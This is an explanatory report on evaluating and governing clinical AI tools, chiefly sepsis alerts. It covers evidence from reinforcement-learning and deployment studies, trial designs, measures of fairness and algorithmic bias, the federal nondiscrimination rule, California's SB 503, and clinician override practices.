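The mortality finding is weak evidence that the recommendations were good. Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's authors, had found a similar pattern for a policy of random doses and for one of no treatment. Patients who received very high doses were usually the sickest, so any policy that mostly recommends lower doses will appear to differ from what clinicians gave the patients who died.

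In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues also criticised the main estimate. They pointed out that giving no drugs scored better than the clinicians' care in most of the study's 500 model runs. They argued that the evaluation counted deaths of very sick patients against the clinicians but mostly ignored those patients when the model would have treated them differently. They also objected to the four-hour intervals. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a vasopressor within a single interval, so the data might show a patient with normal pressure receiving the drug for no apparent reason.

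Komorowski and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the system was a proof of concept and far from ready to direct care. They noted that the critics had built their model on a much smaller group of patients and illustrated it with a single patient. They agreed that the no-drug estimate reflected only the healthiest patients, but denied that the same bias explained their own result, since the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressors than physicians gave.

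That reply rules out one explanation but does not show that the estimate was accurate. An estimator that relies on unusual patients to evaluate the no-drug policy can rely on a different unusual group to evaluate another policy. Komorowski and colleagues also reported that, in 513 of the 750 patient conditions, more than 5% of clinicians' decisions matched the model's choice. This makes the individual recommendations less strange, but few complete treatment histories would match the model's choices and be usable for evaluation. Even if half of all decisions matched, only about one ten-decision history in a thousand would match throughout.

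Later researchers kept many of the same methods. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, found that most subsequent sepsis studies still used four-hour intervals. They compared intervals of one, two, four and eight hours, and policies using one- or two-hour intervals had the best and most stable results. But the pattern depended on the learning method, and the comparison relied on off-policy evaluation. The Bottom Line's *OVISS* reviews a newer study that used reinforcement learning on past records to decide when to start vasopressin in septic shock.

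Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, show how far off a retrospective estimate can be. They trained models to adjust insulin for 30 simulated patients with diabetes, then tested the models on those patients in the simulator. Models trained on data grouped into four-hour intervals did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions they had learned from. Evaluation on the grouped data had predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the models achieved. The predictions were reasonably accurate when the data kept its original timing. A simulator is simpler than a hospital ward, but it let the researchers check the estimates against the models' actual results.

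Such comparisons in patients are rare. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 health care studies of this kind published between 2016 and 2026. Only three tested their models in a prospective human trial, and 45 used only past records.

### Study designs that measure a tool's effect

To learn whether a tool helps, a hospital needs to know what would have happened without it. Comparing outcomes before and after launch is easiest, but a new antibiotic policy or a mild flu season could change outcomes at the same time. Four other designs give better information about either the tool's accuracy or its effect.

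| Design | What the hospital does | What it shows | Ethical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Records scores without showing them to staff | Accuracy when the tool does not influence care | Patients go without alerts that might have helped |
| Staged rollout | Switches the tool on ward by ward, ideally in random order | Effect on outcomes, if the analysis accounts for changes over time | Later wards wait for a possible benefit, and early wards bear the risk of an unproven tool |
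| Randomised trial | Assigns patients, clinicians or wards to care with or without the tool | Average effect on outcomes, with the least risk of bias | One group goes without the tool until the trial ends |
| Withheld alerts | Hides a random share of alerts after launch | Effect of showing an alert, and accuracy without treatment prompted by it | Staff do not see some correct alerts from a tool already in use |

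Silent running is the natural first step because testing a tool before anyone depends on it poses little risk to patients. Reviewers still need to exclude predictions that came after clinicians had started to act. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the Epic Sepsis Model's success at identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 63% when Michigan researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

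*Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) explains that a silent test cannot show how many cases an alert would prevent, because the data contain no information about the effect of responding to the alert. The hypothetical hospital's 300 correct alerts would look the same in the test whether early treatment could prevent 100 cases or none.

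A staged rollout suits a hospital that cannot train every ward at once. Each month, analysts can compare wards that have the alert with wards that are still waiting for it. If managers let the most eager wards go first, differences between the groups may reflect better staffing or leadership rather than the alert, so randomizing the order is worth the inconvenience.

van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomised trial the best test. Such a trial assigns whole groups, such as wards or clinicians, to have the tool or not. Randomising individual patients on one ward is less reliable, since nurses who learn from the alerts may also watch the other patients more closely.

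These trials need many patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sepsis from 5% to 4% of admissions, the hospital would need about 6,700 admissions in each group if it randomised individuals. Randomising wards instead would take more admissions, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. With 500 admissions per ward and even a small correlation of 0.005 between patients on the same ward, the trial would need about 94 wards, so several hospitals would have to take part. Counting deaths would be better than counting recorded sepsis, because an alert cannot change how staff classify a death. But detecting a fall in mortality from 2% to 1.8% would take about 73,000 admissions per group, even before allowing for the similarity within wards.

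A hospital can keep measuring the tool's effect after launch by withholding some alerts at random. For example, if it hides 10% of the 1,500 alerts, about 30 of those 150 patients develop sepsis (20%), compared with 180 of the 1,350 whose alerts staff see (13%). The difference estimates the benefit of showing the alert. The hospital can also use the hidden alerts to estimate the tool's accuracy without the effect of treatment. A 20% rate among all 1,500 patients would mean 300 correct alerts, as in the silent test. The hospital could also retrain the tool on data from the patients whose alerts were hidden, giving them extra weight to represent everyone with an alert.

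If the alert works as assumed, hiding those 150 alerts causes about ten extra cases of sepsis a year. The margin of error for the difference in sepsis rates would be nearly 7 percentage points, about as large as the difference. Hiding half the alerts would cut the margin to about 4 points but cause 50 extra cases. Withholding alerts is easiest to justify while nobody knows whether they help. An ethics committee should review the plan and set a rule for stopping early. Staff also need to know that some alerts are hidden, because treating the absence of an alert as reassurance could make the harm worse.

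### TREWS and newer outcome studies

One of the largest deployment studies to report an outcome examined the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis tool developed at Johns Hopkins. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, Adams and colleagues studied more than 590,000 patient encounters at several sites. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed.

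This result supports responding promptly to TREWS alerts, but it does not measure the effect of installing TREWS, because both groups had alerts. Clinicians may have responded late because the ward was crowded or the patient's symptoms were puzzling, and either could raise the risk of death. They may also have responded fastest to the patients who looked sickest, which would make the benefit of a prompt response seem smaller than it was. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, classifies the study as a cohort study, although one commentary calls it a trial.

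TREWS was also more accurate in use than the first Epic model. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports a sensitivity of 82% across 469,419 screened encounters. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the 31,591 alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. Because they saw the alert before confirming sepsis, the 38% could be somewhat too high.

Only three of the 11 studies in the systematic review went beyond diagnostic accuracy to examine what happened after deployment. One was a cluster randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of septic patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of reaching the emergency department, compared with about 60% under usual care. Because the trial was randomised, it provides stronger causal evidence than the TREWS study. Faster antibiotics are a step towards better survival, but this result doesn't prove that more patients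 survived.

ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports that hospital deaths among patients flagged by a digital sepsis alert in northwest London fell by 14% in relative terms. The chance of getting intravenous antibiotics in the first hour rose by 35%. This summary comes from the group that evaluated the programme and does not report a randomised comparison.

In a newer study, Nahass and colleagues tested a system that leaves less to the clinician's response because its alerts call the hospital's rapid response team automatically. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, reported that the automatic calls were associated with fewer inpatient deaths. Staff did not choose which alerts to pass on, so the finding is less open to the bias in the TREWS comparison, though the association could still reflect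 other changes in care. The team also had more calls to answer, so a hospital that copies the system needs enough staff to respond to them.

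## Equity reviews of unequal errors and unequal effects

An alert can reduce deaths across a hospital and still miss a larger share of cases in some groups of patients than in others. Suppose the hospital's sepsis alert finds 198 of 300 septic patients in group A (66% sensitivity) and 102 of 200 in group B (51%). Reviewers who look only at the total won't see this difference, because 300 of 500 is 60%, the same sensitivity given in the tool's documentation.

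Equity reviewers need to find out whether the tool errs more often for some groups, whether it predicts the wrong thing for them, and whether its use widens gaps in care. A tool can do well on one of these questions and badly on another, and each problem needs a different fix.

### Unequal errors, wrong targets and wider gaps

A tool often makes more errors for patients who were underrepresented in its training data. In its analysis of a California bill on bias in clinical AI, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) notes that historical datasets frequently over-represent white people because they have used health care at higher rates. Faulty measurements can also cause unequal errors. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, can read too high in patients with dark skin. A model that relies on those readings may rate these patients as healthier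 than they are, and more data from the same sensors would not correct the readings.

A tool predicts the wrong thing when its developer trains it on a substitute for what clinicians care about. Suppose clinicians recognise sepsis less often in patients who speak little English, and a developer trains a model on the diagnoses those clinicians recorded. The model will learn to miss sepsis more often in these patients too, but it will look accurate if reviewers check it against recorded diagnoses.

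Even accurate predictions can widen gaps in care. The Assembly committee describes an algorithm, examined by the University of California San Francisco, that predicted which patients would miss an appointment so that clinics could double-book the slot. Clinics double-booked poor and marginalised patients more often than others. The predictions may well have been right, since people without a car or paid leave do miss more appointments. But double-booked patients who turn up may wait longer or get a shorter visit, so those who already had the worst access to care could lose more of it.

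The sepsis alert could widen a gap in the same way if staff responded to it unevenly. In the example below, the alert is equally sensitive for both groups and prompt treatment prevents a third of cases, but staff are less likely to respond promptly when the patient needs an interpreter.

| | English speakers | Patients who need an interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases if staff saw no alerts | 400 | 100 |
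| Of those, patients the alert flags | 240 (60%) | 60 (60%) |
| Alerts with a prompt response | 90% | 60% |
| Cases prevented | 72 (18%) | 12 (12%) |
| Sepsis cases recorded | 328 | 88 |
| Recorded cases with an alert | 168 | 48 |
| Measured sensitivity | 51% | 55% |

Both groups benefit, but English speakers benefit more. A review that compared only measured sensitivity would instead find a small disadvantage for English speakers, because staff prevented a larger share of their cases and prevented cases do not appear in the records. Reviewers should also compare how quickly patients in each group were assessed and treated. The remedy here is faster access to interpreters, and the model can stay as it is.

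A tool can also use race directly as an input. The Assembly committee describes a calculator from 2007 that estimated whether a patient who had given birth by caesarean could safely have a vaginal birth next time. It predicted a lower chance of success for Black and Latino patients than for similar white patients, and the committee says doctors performed more caesareans on them as a result. Correcting the calculator from patient records was difficult, because they can't show whether a patient who had a caesarean could have given birth vaginally.

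Language models can pick up similar ideas from text. A legislative analysis in CalMatters' record of the California bill cites a 2023 study of four models. All four repeated race-based medicine in some answers, and their answers sometimes changed when researchers repeated a question. Those models are long out of date, but the method is still useful. A hospital can give its current assistant the same case several times, change only the patient's stated race, and have clinicians compare the advice.

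### How a cost prediction passed over sicker Black patients

The best-known example of a wrong target is a commercial tool that helped health systems choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing time and easier appointments. The Assembly committee names Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, as the developer.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the tool's scores with the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for its programme and asked physicians to consider others above the 55th percentile.

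The tool did not use race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But the Black patients were sicker. At the cut-off for automatic identification, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Health systems had spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so accurate predictions of spending underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

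To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then worked with the developer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than white patients. When the team replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. In the fact sheet *SB 503*, Weber Pierson, the state senator who wrote the California bill, cites this reduction as evidence that developers can fix bias. The fact sheet mistakenly calls the developer a maker of large language models.

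The study tested the new index only on records. It did not report whether health systems switched to the index or whether more Black patients got help. It does show that a review limited to accuracy would have passed the original tool, because it predicted its chosen target well. Reviewers also have to ask what the target is and compare patients on an independent measure of need.

### Why fairness measures conflict

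Once reviewers trust the target, they still have to decide what equal performance means. If the condition is more common in one group, an imperfect tool cannot have the same sensitivity, positive predictive value and false-positive rate in every group, although it seems reasonable to want all three.

Suppose a share *p* of *N* patients have sepsis, and an alert for it has sensitivity *s* and positive predictive value *v*.

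- The alert correctly flags *spN* patients.
- Correct alerts make up a share *v* of all alerts, so there are *spN*/*v* alerts in total.
- The number of false alerts is therefore *spN*(1 − *v*)/*v*.
- There are (1 − *p*)*N* patients without sepsis.

Dividing the false alerts by the patients without sepsis gives the false-positive rate, *f*:

*f* = *s* × [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*)/*v*].

If two groups have the same *s* and *v*, they can have the same *f* only if they also have the same *p*. The exceptions are an alert that is never wrong when it fires and one that detects no cases. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in 2017 in work on scores that predict reoffending.

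Suppose that of the hypothetical hospital's 10,000 admissions, 7,500 are patients in group A, where 4% have sepsis, and 2,500 are patients in group B, where 8% do. This time the alert has a sensitivity of 60% and a positive predictive value of 20% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 7,500 | 2,500 |
| Patients with sepsis | 300 (4%) | 200 (8%) |
| Correct alerts | 180 | 120 |
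| False alerts | 720 | 480 |
| Patients without sepsis | 7,200 | 2,300 |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 21% |

The tool detects the same share of septic patients in groups A and B, and its alerts are equally likely to be correct in both. But a patient without sepsis is twice as likely to have a needless work-up in group B as in group A.

The hospital could aim for equal false-positive rates instead. If the alert still found 60% of septic patients in each group but wrongly flagged 12.6% of patients without sepsis in each, its positive predictive value would be about 17% in group A and 29% in group B. Nurses would have good reason to take an alert for a patient in group B more seriously. The identity only rules out having all three measures equal, and whether a real model could reach either result depends on how well it ranks patients within each group.

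### How a committee can choose a measure

The choice depends on what staff do with the output and which mistake does the most harm.

| Use of the output | Mistake that does most harm | What to compare first |
|---|---|---|
| Send a nurse to check for sepsis | Missing a septic patient | Sensitivity |
| Withhold opioids because of a predicted risk of misuse | Leaving a patient in pain because of a false alarm | False-positive rate |
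| Fill places in a care programme | Passing over a sicker patient | Illness among patients with the same score |
| Show a percentage risk that guides treatment | Overstating or understating the risk | Calibration in each group |

For the sepsis alert, the committee might compare sensitivity first, because a missed case can be fatal, while a needless bedside assessment takes a few minutes. It should then compare positive predictive value, because if nearly all alerts for one group are false, nurses may start to respond more slowly to that group's alerts.

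As with the limits for safety reviews, the committee should choose its main measure and decide how large a gap requires action before it sees the results. Otherwise, somebody can usually find a measure on which the tool looks fair. Patients from the affected groups should have a say in these choices because they will live with the errors.

When reviewers find a gap, closing it is not enough by itself. With sensitivities of 66% in group A and 51% in group B, the hospital could equalize them by raising the alert threshold for group A until its sensitivity fell to 51%. The alert would then miss 45 more septic patients without helping anyone in group B.

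Lowering the threshold for group B alone would find more of its septic patients. But if the groups differ by race, the hospital would be treating patients differently because of race, and it should take legal advice first. It could also lower the threshold for everyone, though this would cause more false alerts, or look for the cause of the gap. If group B's blood results reach the model later because more of those patients are on a ward with slow collections, speeding up collections may help more than any change to the model.

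### What reviewers can learn about small groups

Many patient groups are too small for a single hospital to measure error rates precisely. The small hospital that tested its vendor's claim had 50 septic patients a year, and with that many patients, a sensitivity of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

Reviewers can easily miss a real gap in a group this small. Suppose the alert truly finds 60% of the other 450 septic patients but only 50% of this group. A year of data would show a statistically significant difference only about one time in four. Reviewers should therefore report the margin of error and never write "no difference found" without it. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 370 septic patients from this group, or more than seven years of admissions, and the hospital would probably have replaced the model by then.

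Pooling data from several hospitals is quicker. Eight similar hospitals could supply 400 septic patients from the group in one year, which gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The hospitals would need to use the same model version and definition of sepsis. They would also need to examine each site separately, because differences between hospitals can look like differences between groups.

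Suppose the alert finds 70% of septic patients at a city hospital and 50% at a county hospital, regardless of group. If 80% of one group's septic patients go to the county hospital and 80% of everyone else's go to the city hospital, the alert finds 54% of that group's septic patients overall and 66% of everyone else's. The group's septic patients are missed more often, but the fix is to change the county hospital's threshold or data.

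Analysts can also adjust a small group's result part of the way towards the overall figure. If the alert found 10 of 20 patients in a group and 60% of patients overall, the adjusted estimate for the group might be 57% instead of 50%. Adjusted estimates vary less from year to year, but a serious problem in a small group will look milder than it is, so reviewers should see the raw count as well.

Missing demographic records add uncertainty that the margin of error doesn't include. Suppose the alert flagged 26 of the 40 septic patients recorded as Spanish speakers, or 65%. If another ten septic patients spoke Spanish but had no language on file, the true figure could be as low as 52% or as high as 72%. Patients who arrive too ill to answer questions, or without an interpreter, are more likely to have gaps in their records, so leaving them out can bias the result. Reviewers can show "not recorded"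 as a separate group, and the hospital can ask patients again once they are well enough. Hospitals have good reason not to record some characteristics, such as immigration status.

Combinations of characteristics matter because a tool can work well for women overall and for Black patients overall but poorly for Black women. Checking every combination is not practical. Two sexes, five racial or ethnic groups and three age bands make 30 combinations, so the hypothetical hospital's 500 septic patients a year would average 17 per combination. The margin of error for a group of 17 is about 23 percentage points. If each of 30 comparisons has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 79% chance of at least one. The committee can instead choose in advance a few combinations that it has a clinical reason to worry about.

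For the smallest groups, reading charts is more informative than statistics. In a group with 50 septic patients, the alert misses about 20, and a clinician can read all 20 charts. They may show that nobody drew blood for many hours, or that a nurse wrote "no complaints" about a patient who had no interpreter. The clinician should also read some missed cases from other groups, since delayed blood tests may affect everyone. Ideally, the clinician would not know which group each patient belongs to.

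### The federal nondiscrimination rule

US hospitals have a legal reason to do this work. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024, HHS issued a rule applying it to decision support, 45 CFR 92.210. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) in California, which set out the rule's text, it contains three duties:

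- A covered organisation must not discriminate through its use of patient care decision support tools.
- It must make reasonable efforts, on a continuing basis, to identify tools with inputs that measure one of the protected characteristics.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The rule applies to any automated or non-automated tool that supports clinical decisions, including AI, flowcharts, formulas and calculators. It binds hospitals, clinics, physicians' practices, nursing homes and insurers that receive HHS funds, but not the companies that develop the tools. Hospitals had until May 2025 to start identifying tools and reducing risks.

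When HHS issued the rule, it set no numerical threshold for "reasonable efforts" but said it would consider an organisation's size and resources, whether the organisation used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had disclosed about possible discrimination, and whether the organisation had a process for evaluating its tools. A current statement of intended use and a dated equity review would therefore help the hypothetical hospital show that it had complied.

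Whether a hospital has a duty to identify a tool depends on the tool's inputs. The sepsis alert uses age, so it belongs on the hospital's list. Optum's tool used age and sex but not race, so a hospital that listed it and examined only those two inputs would have missed the racial bias. The general ban on discrimination applies regardless of inputs, but a hospital that relies on the list alone can overlook tools like this one.

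No repeal or amendment of 92.210 was known by early December 2026. ONC still cited the nondiscrimination rule as a protection in late October, when it removed model cards. However, a related change may weaken enforcement. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a 2026 final rule under which HHS will no longer use disparate impact to establish discrimination under Title VI. That part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes.

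Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice harms one group much more than others without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended it. Most bias in learned tools is unintended. The choice of cost as a target, for example, was not meant to exclude Black patients. Section 1557 borrows its enforcement mechanisms from Title VI and other civil rights laws, so HHS may now be less willing to act on unintended racial bias in a clinical tool. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI, so patients could not use that law to make up for any drop in HHS enforcement. Hospitals must still identify tools and reduce risks, and neither duty depends on proof of intent, but it is unclear how actively HHS will enforce them.

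### What California's SB 503 requires

California has added a law that also covers developers. According to *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, an analysis by the law firm Reed Smith, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 503 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The effective date is four days after the federal duty to supply source attributes ends.

GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026) reproduces the signed text, which applies to "clinical decision support systems", defined as AI systems whose prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis aids clinical decisions about the timing of care, diagnosis or treatment. A deployer is a health facility, clinic, physician's office or group practice that uses such a system. A developer is anyone, including a deployer, who designs, codes, substantially modifies or otherwise produces one for commercial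 or public use.

A biased impact is an adverse impact on an individual based on their protected characteristics. Adverse impacts include worse access to care, quality of care or outcomes.

| Duty | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Reasonable efforts to identify systems with a known or reasonably foreseeable risk of biased impacts | The same |
| Document | Supply the information listed below for those systems | None |
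| Monitor | None | Monitor those systems regularly |
| Mitigate | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk | Reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce the risk |

For each system identified as risky, the developer must give deployers:

1. a statement of the intended uses and the known or reasonably foreseeable risks
2. a high-level summary of the types of training data, including how representative the data are demographically, if that information is available
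3. an account of how the developer evaluated performance, limitations and the mitigation of biased impacts
4. a high-level summary of how the developer vetted the training datasets and judged whether the data sources were suitable or biased
5. the intended benefits and expected outputs
6. any known or reasonably foreseeable risk of biased impacts, and the efforts to reduce it
7. recommendations for using and monitoring the system and for reducing risks
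8. any other documentation that deployers reasonably need to understand the outputs and monitor for biased impacts.

The developer must supply these when the deployer asks or at the initial sale, whichever comes first, and again when it releases a material update. Instead of creating its own format, the developer may follow a widely adopted industry standard or provide the results of regular impact assessments. CHAI's model card could plausibly serve as that standard, though the law does not name it.

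The list does not mention sensitivity or alert rates, and developers could satisfy much of it with general descriptions. Hospitals can use the last item to ask for more, because it is hard to monitor for biased impacts without results for each patient group and the number of patients behind each figure.

A developer must provide the documents only for systems identified as having a foreseeable risk, which gives it a reason not to search thoroughly for risks. But deployers have the same duty to identify risky systems, and the law does not require that the developer be the one to identify them. A hospital that identifies a risk should tell the developer in writing and request the documents on that basis.

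The rules are slightly unclear for hospitals that build their own tools. A hospital that develops a system for internal use need not write items 2 to 8 if it has equivalent information readily available, but this exemption does not cover the statement of intended uses. However, the definition of a developer refers to systems made for "commercial or public use", which may exclude purely internal tools. It is safer for these hospitals to write the one-page statement anyway.

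SB 503 and the federal rule overlap but neither contains the other.

| | Federal rule | SB 503 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Health organisations that receive HHS funds | Developers, health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices |
| Tools | Any tool that supports clinical decisions, including paper flowcharts | AI systems only |
| What brings a tool under review | An input that measures a protected characteristic | A known or foreseeable risk of biased impact |
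| Protected characteristics | Race, colour, national origin, sex, age, disability | The state civil rights act's list, which adds religion, sexual orientation, primary language, immigration status and others but omits age |
| Monitoring | Not mentioned | Regular |

California's SB 503 lists more characteristics than federal law does, and legislative analysts called its list broader, but it omits age. A sepsis alert that misses more cases in patients over 80 would therefore raise a question of age discrimination under federal law but not, on that ground alone, under SB 503. A hospital that must comply with both should review age as well as the characteristics on the state's list.

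SB 503 also leaves out two of the examples that lawmakers used to argue for it. Earlier versions covered AI used to allocate health care resources, and in September the senator who wrote the bill still described it that way in San Bernardino American News' *California's AI Oversight* (2026). The signed text does not mention resource allocation, so a score like Optum's is covered only if choosing patients for a care programme is a decision about treatment or the timing of care. It also excludes most appointment management, which probably exempts software that decides which patients to double-book.

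SB 503 does not define "regularly" or specify which measure of bias to use or how large a gap is acceptable. A floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025) suggests that monitoring may involve following research on which systems are prone to bias, comparing the training data with local patients, testing different calibrations and adjusting the model. A large health system can do this, but a two-physician office would have to rely on its vendor. For the sepsis alert, the hypothetical hospital could add results by group to its existing reviews and keep a dated record of what it found and did.

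SB 503 names no enforcement agency and sets no penalty. Prosecutors may be able to enforce it through California's general law on unfair business practices, which lets them sue over conduct that breaks other laws. Even so, Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), which reviews the governor's decisions on several clinical AI bills that autumn, calls SB 503's obligations substantive. Complying with SB 503 is no defence to a claim of unlawful discrimination.

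### The tests, audits and reports that lawmakers dropped

Earlier versions of the bill would have required someone outside the hospital to check for bias, or at least see the results. CalMatters' record shows how the main duty to check for bias changed.

| Version | Main checking duty |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Developers and health facilities test for bias on the facility's own patients; a state board designs a standard test and an optional certificate |
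| April 2025 | Developers make sure that tools are tested at least every three years |
| June 2025 | No fixed test; deployers monitor regularly |
| July 2025 | Independent auditors assess developers every year from 2030, and developers publish a summary |
| September 2025 | No audits; developers and deployers report to the state health department from 2027, and the department publishes the reports |
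| August 2026 | No reports to the state; developers give documentation to deployers |

Some summaries of the law are out of date. GovBuddy still describes it as requiring deployers to report to the state every year, but the signed text printed below that description contains no such requirement.

The Assembly privacy committee added the audits because it doubted that anyone could otherwise tell whether developers and deployers were meeting their duties. It chose 2030 to give a market for auditors time to develop. Farouk (2025) had written for the California Hospital Association in early July that the June amendments resolved its concerns.

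A month later, the California Hospital Association (2025) opposed the audits, arguing that developers would pass the cost on to hospitals, and through them to the state's Medicaid programme and public employees' insurance premiums. The association knew of only one company in California that claimed to do such audits, and said there were no accepted standards for auditors or for the tools. It also said it was unclear whether auditors would judge a developer's efforts or certify that a tool was free of bias.

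The objection about standards was strong because fairness measures can conflict. Two competent auditors could disagree about the same sepsis alert if one compared sensitivity and the other compared false-positive rates. The uncertainty about the auditors' role was easier to fix. The bill asked them to assess whether the developer had complied with its duties, and one more sentence could have confirmed that this meant assessing the developer's efforts. The association did not estimate the cost. The University of California raised a similar worry, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025). It expected vendors to pass on their audit costs and thought the requirement would discourage academic medical centres from developing their own tools.

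The health department estimated that state oversight would also cost about $9.3 million a year and require 47 staff to write regulations defining "reasonable efforts" and check that facilities were making them. The legislature avoided that expense by dropping the department's role, but as a result no agency is responsible for defining "reasonable efforts."

Lawmakers shelved the bill in September 2025 and revived it the following August. After the final amendments, the Assembly passed it 70 to 1 and the Senate agreed 39 to 0.

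### The veto request and the supporters' case

ATA Action (2025), the telehealth industry's lobbying group, said it had no concerns about the bill until it included the audits. By 2026 the bill no longer included them, but ATA Action (2026) still asked the governor to veto it. The group supported the bill's aim but objected to three features of the text.

It argued that the bill did not protect trade secrets in the documents developers must hand over. The signed law has no confidentiality clause, but it requires disclosure to deployers, not to the public, and asks only for high-level summaries of training data. A confidentiality term in the purchase contract would solve much of the problem.

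ATA Action also objected that the law defines a biased impact by its effect on an individual, while other California laws compare groups. It called the definition vague and potentially unenforceable because one patient's outcome can be worse for many clinical reasons. This criticism of the drafting is fair, since if the alert misses one woman with sepsis, nobody can tell from her case alone whether her sex played a part. But the duties concern the *risk* of biased impacts, and the natural way to estimate that risk is to compare groups. A hospital that does so is probably reading the law sensibly, though no court has yet said so.

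Its remaining complaint was that developers of FDA-cleared products would have to do the same work twice. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, made the same point in its opposition letter, arguing, according to CalMatters' summary, that FDA already reviews how developers reduce unwanted bias and test devices on the intended patients. That is a reasonable case for letting developers reuse their FDA documents, but hospitals also use many decision-support tools that FDA never reviews, and FDA clearance cannot show how a device performs on a particular hospital's patients.

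TechNet, a technology industry group, complained in 2025 that the bill could reach any company whose AI somebody happened to use in health care. In the final version, the duty to identify risks applies only to systems "developed for use by deployers", which suggests that it does not cover a general chatbot made for the public.

Most supporters were organisations that buy or use these tools. The California Medical Association, Kaiser Permanente, the state's health plans and others argued that small clinics, rural hospitals and independent practices need basic information before they buy AI. Large systems can get it in negotiations, and the bill would give everyone the same access. These groups had an interest in a law that makes vendors do the paperwork, but the problem they described is real. Reed Smith also expects deployers to welcome the duty, because developers are generally unwilling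 to provide such documents.

The argument that the bill served patients' interests came mainly from lawmakers. The bill's author, a physician, told San Bernardino American News that AI trained on biased data could repeat false beliefs, such as that Black people naturally have lower lung capacity. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee examined the bill, stressed that the bill protects every group on the state's list, including women.

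Oakland Privacy, a citizens' group, supported it for another reason, arguing in 2025 that California should copy the federal nondiscrimination duties into state law before federal agencies reinterpreted them. HHS removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules the following year.

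## Override, opt-out and suspension as safeguards

Reviews can take months to find a fault in a tool. Until then, patients depend on staff who can reject a wrong output, stop using a tool they distrust or get it switched off. These actions differ in who decides, how many patients the decision affects and how long it lasts, though people often call all of them "overriding the AI".

| | Who decides | Patients affected | How long it lasts |
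|---|---|---|---|
| Override | The clinician treating the patient | One | For one output |
| Opt-out | A clinician or a unit | Everyone that clinician or unit treats | Until the clinician or unit chooses to use the tool again |
| Suspension | The institution | Everyone the tool covers | Until the institution switches the tool back on |

A patient's refusal is different from a clinician's override. When a patient declines antibiotics after a sepsis alert, the physician may still think the alert was right. If the record system files the refusal as an override, reviewers will count a correct alert as one that a clinician rejected.

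### Three borderline cases

Senator Ed Markey told a Senate hearing about nurses who cannot override software "without the permission of a supervisor who is three floors away", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. These nurses can ask for an override, but a supervisor who has not examined the patient decides. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives the example of Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse in Sacramento who received a sepsis alert that she was sure had not accounted for her patient's leukaemia. Hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an override.

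That rule makes some sense, because a nurse who wrongly stops a sepsis work-up could cause a patient's death. But the hospital could let the nurse hold the treatment and call the physician in the same step. The nurse would then have a real override of the protocol, and the physician would still make the diagnosis.

A surgeon who never opens a risk calculator has opted out if the hospital lets surgeons choose whether to use it. If policy requires it before every major operation, she is breaking the policy, and her department should find out why. Neither case is an override, because she has seen no output to reject. Reviewers need to know in both cases, since counting her patients among those treated with the tool would make any estimate of its effect less accurate. The software can record whether anyone opened the calculator, so she doesn't have to fill in a form.

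Muting a ward's alerts counts as an opt-out if the senior nurse and physician agreed to it, told the staff and recorded the date. If one nurse silences the alerts without telling anyone, the covering physician may assume that the patients are well. In that case, the hospital should restore the alerts or openly suspend them on that ward.

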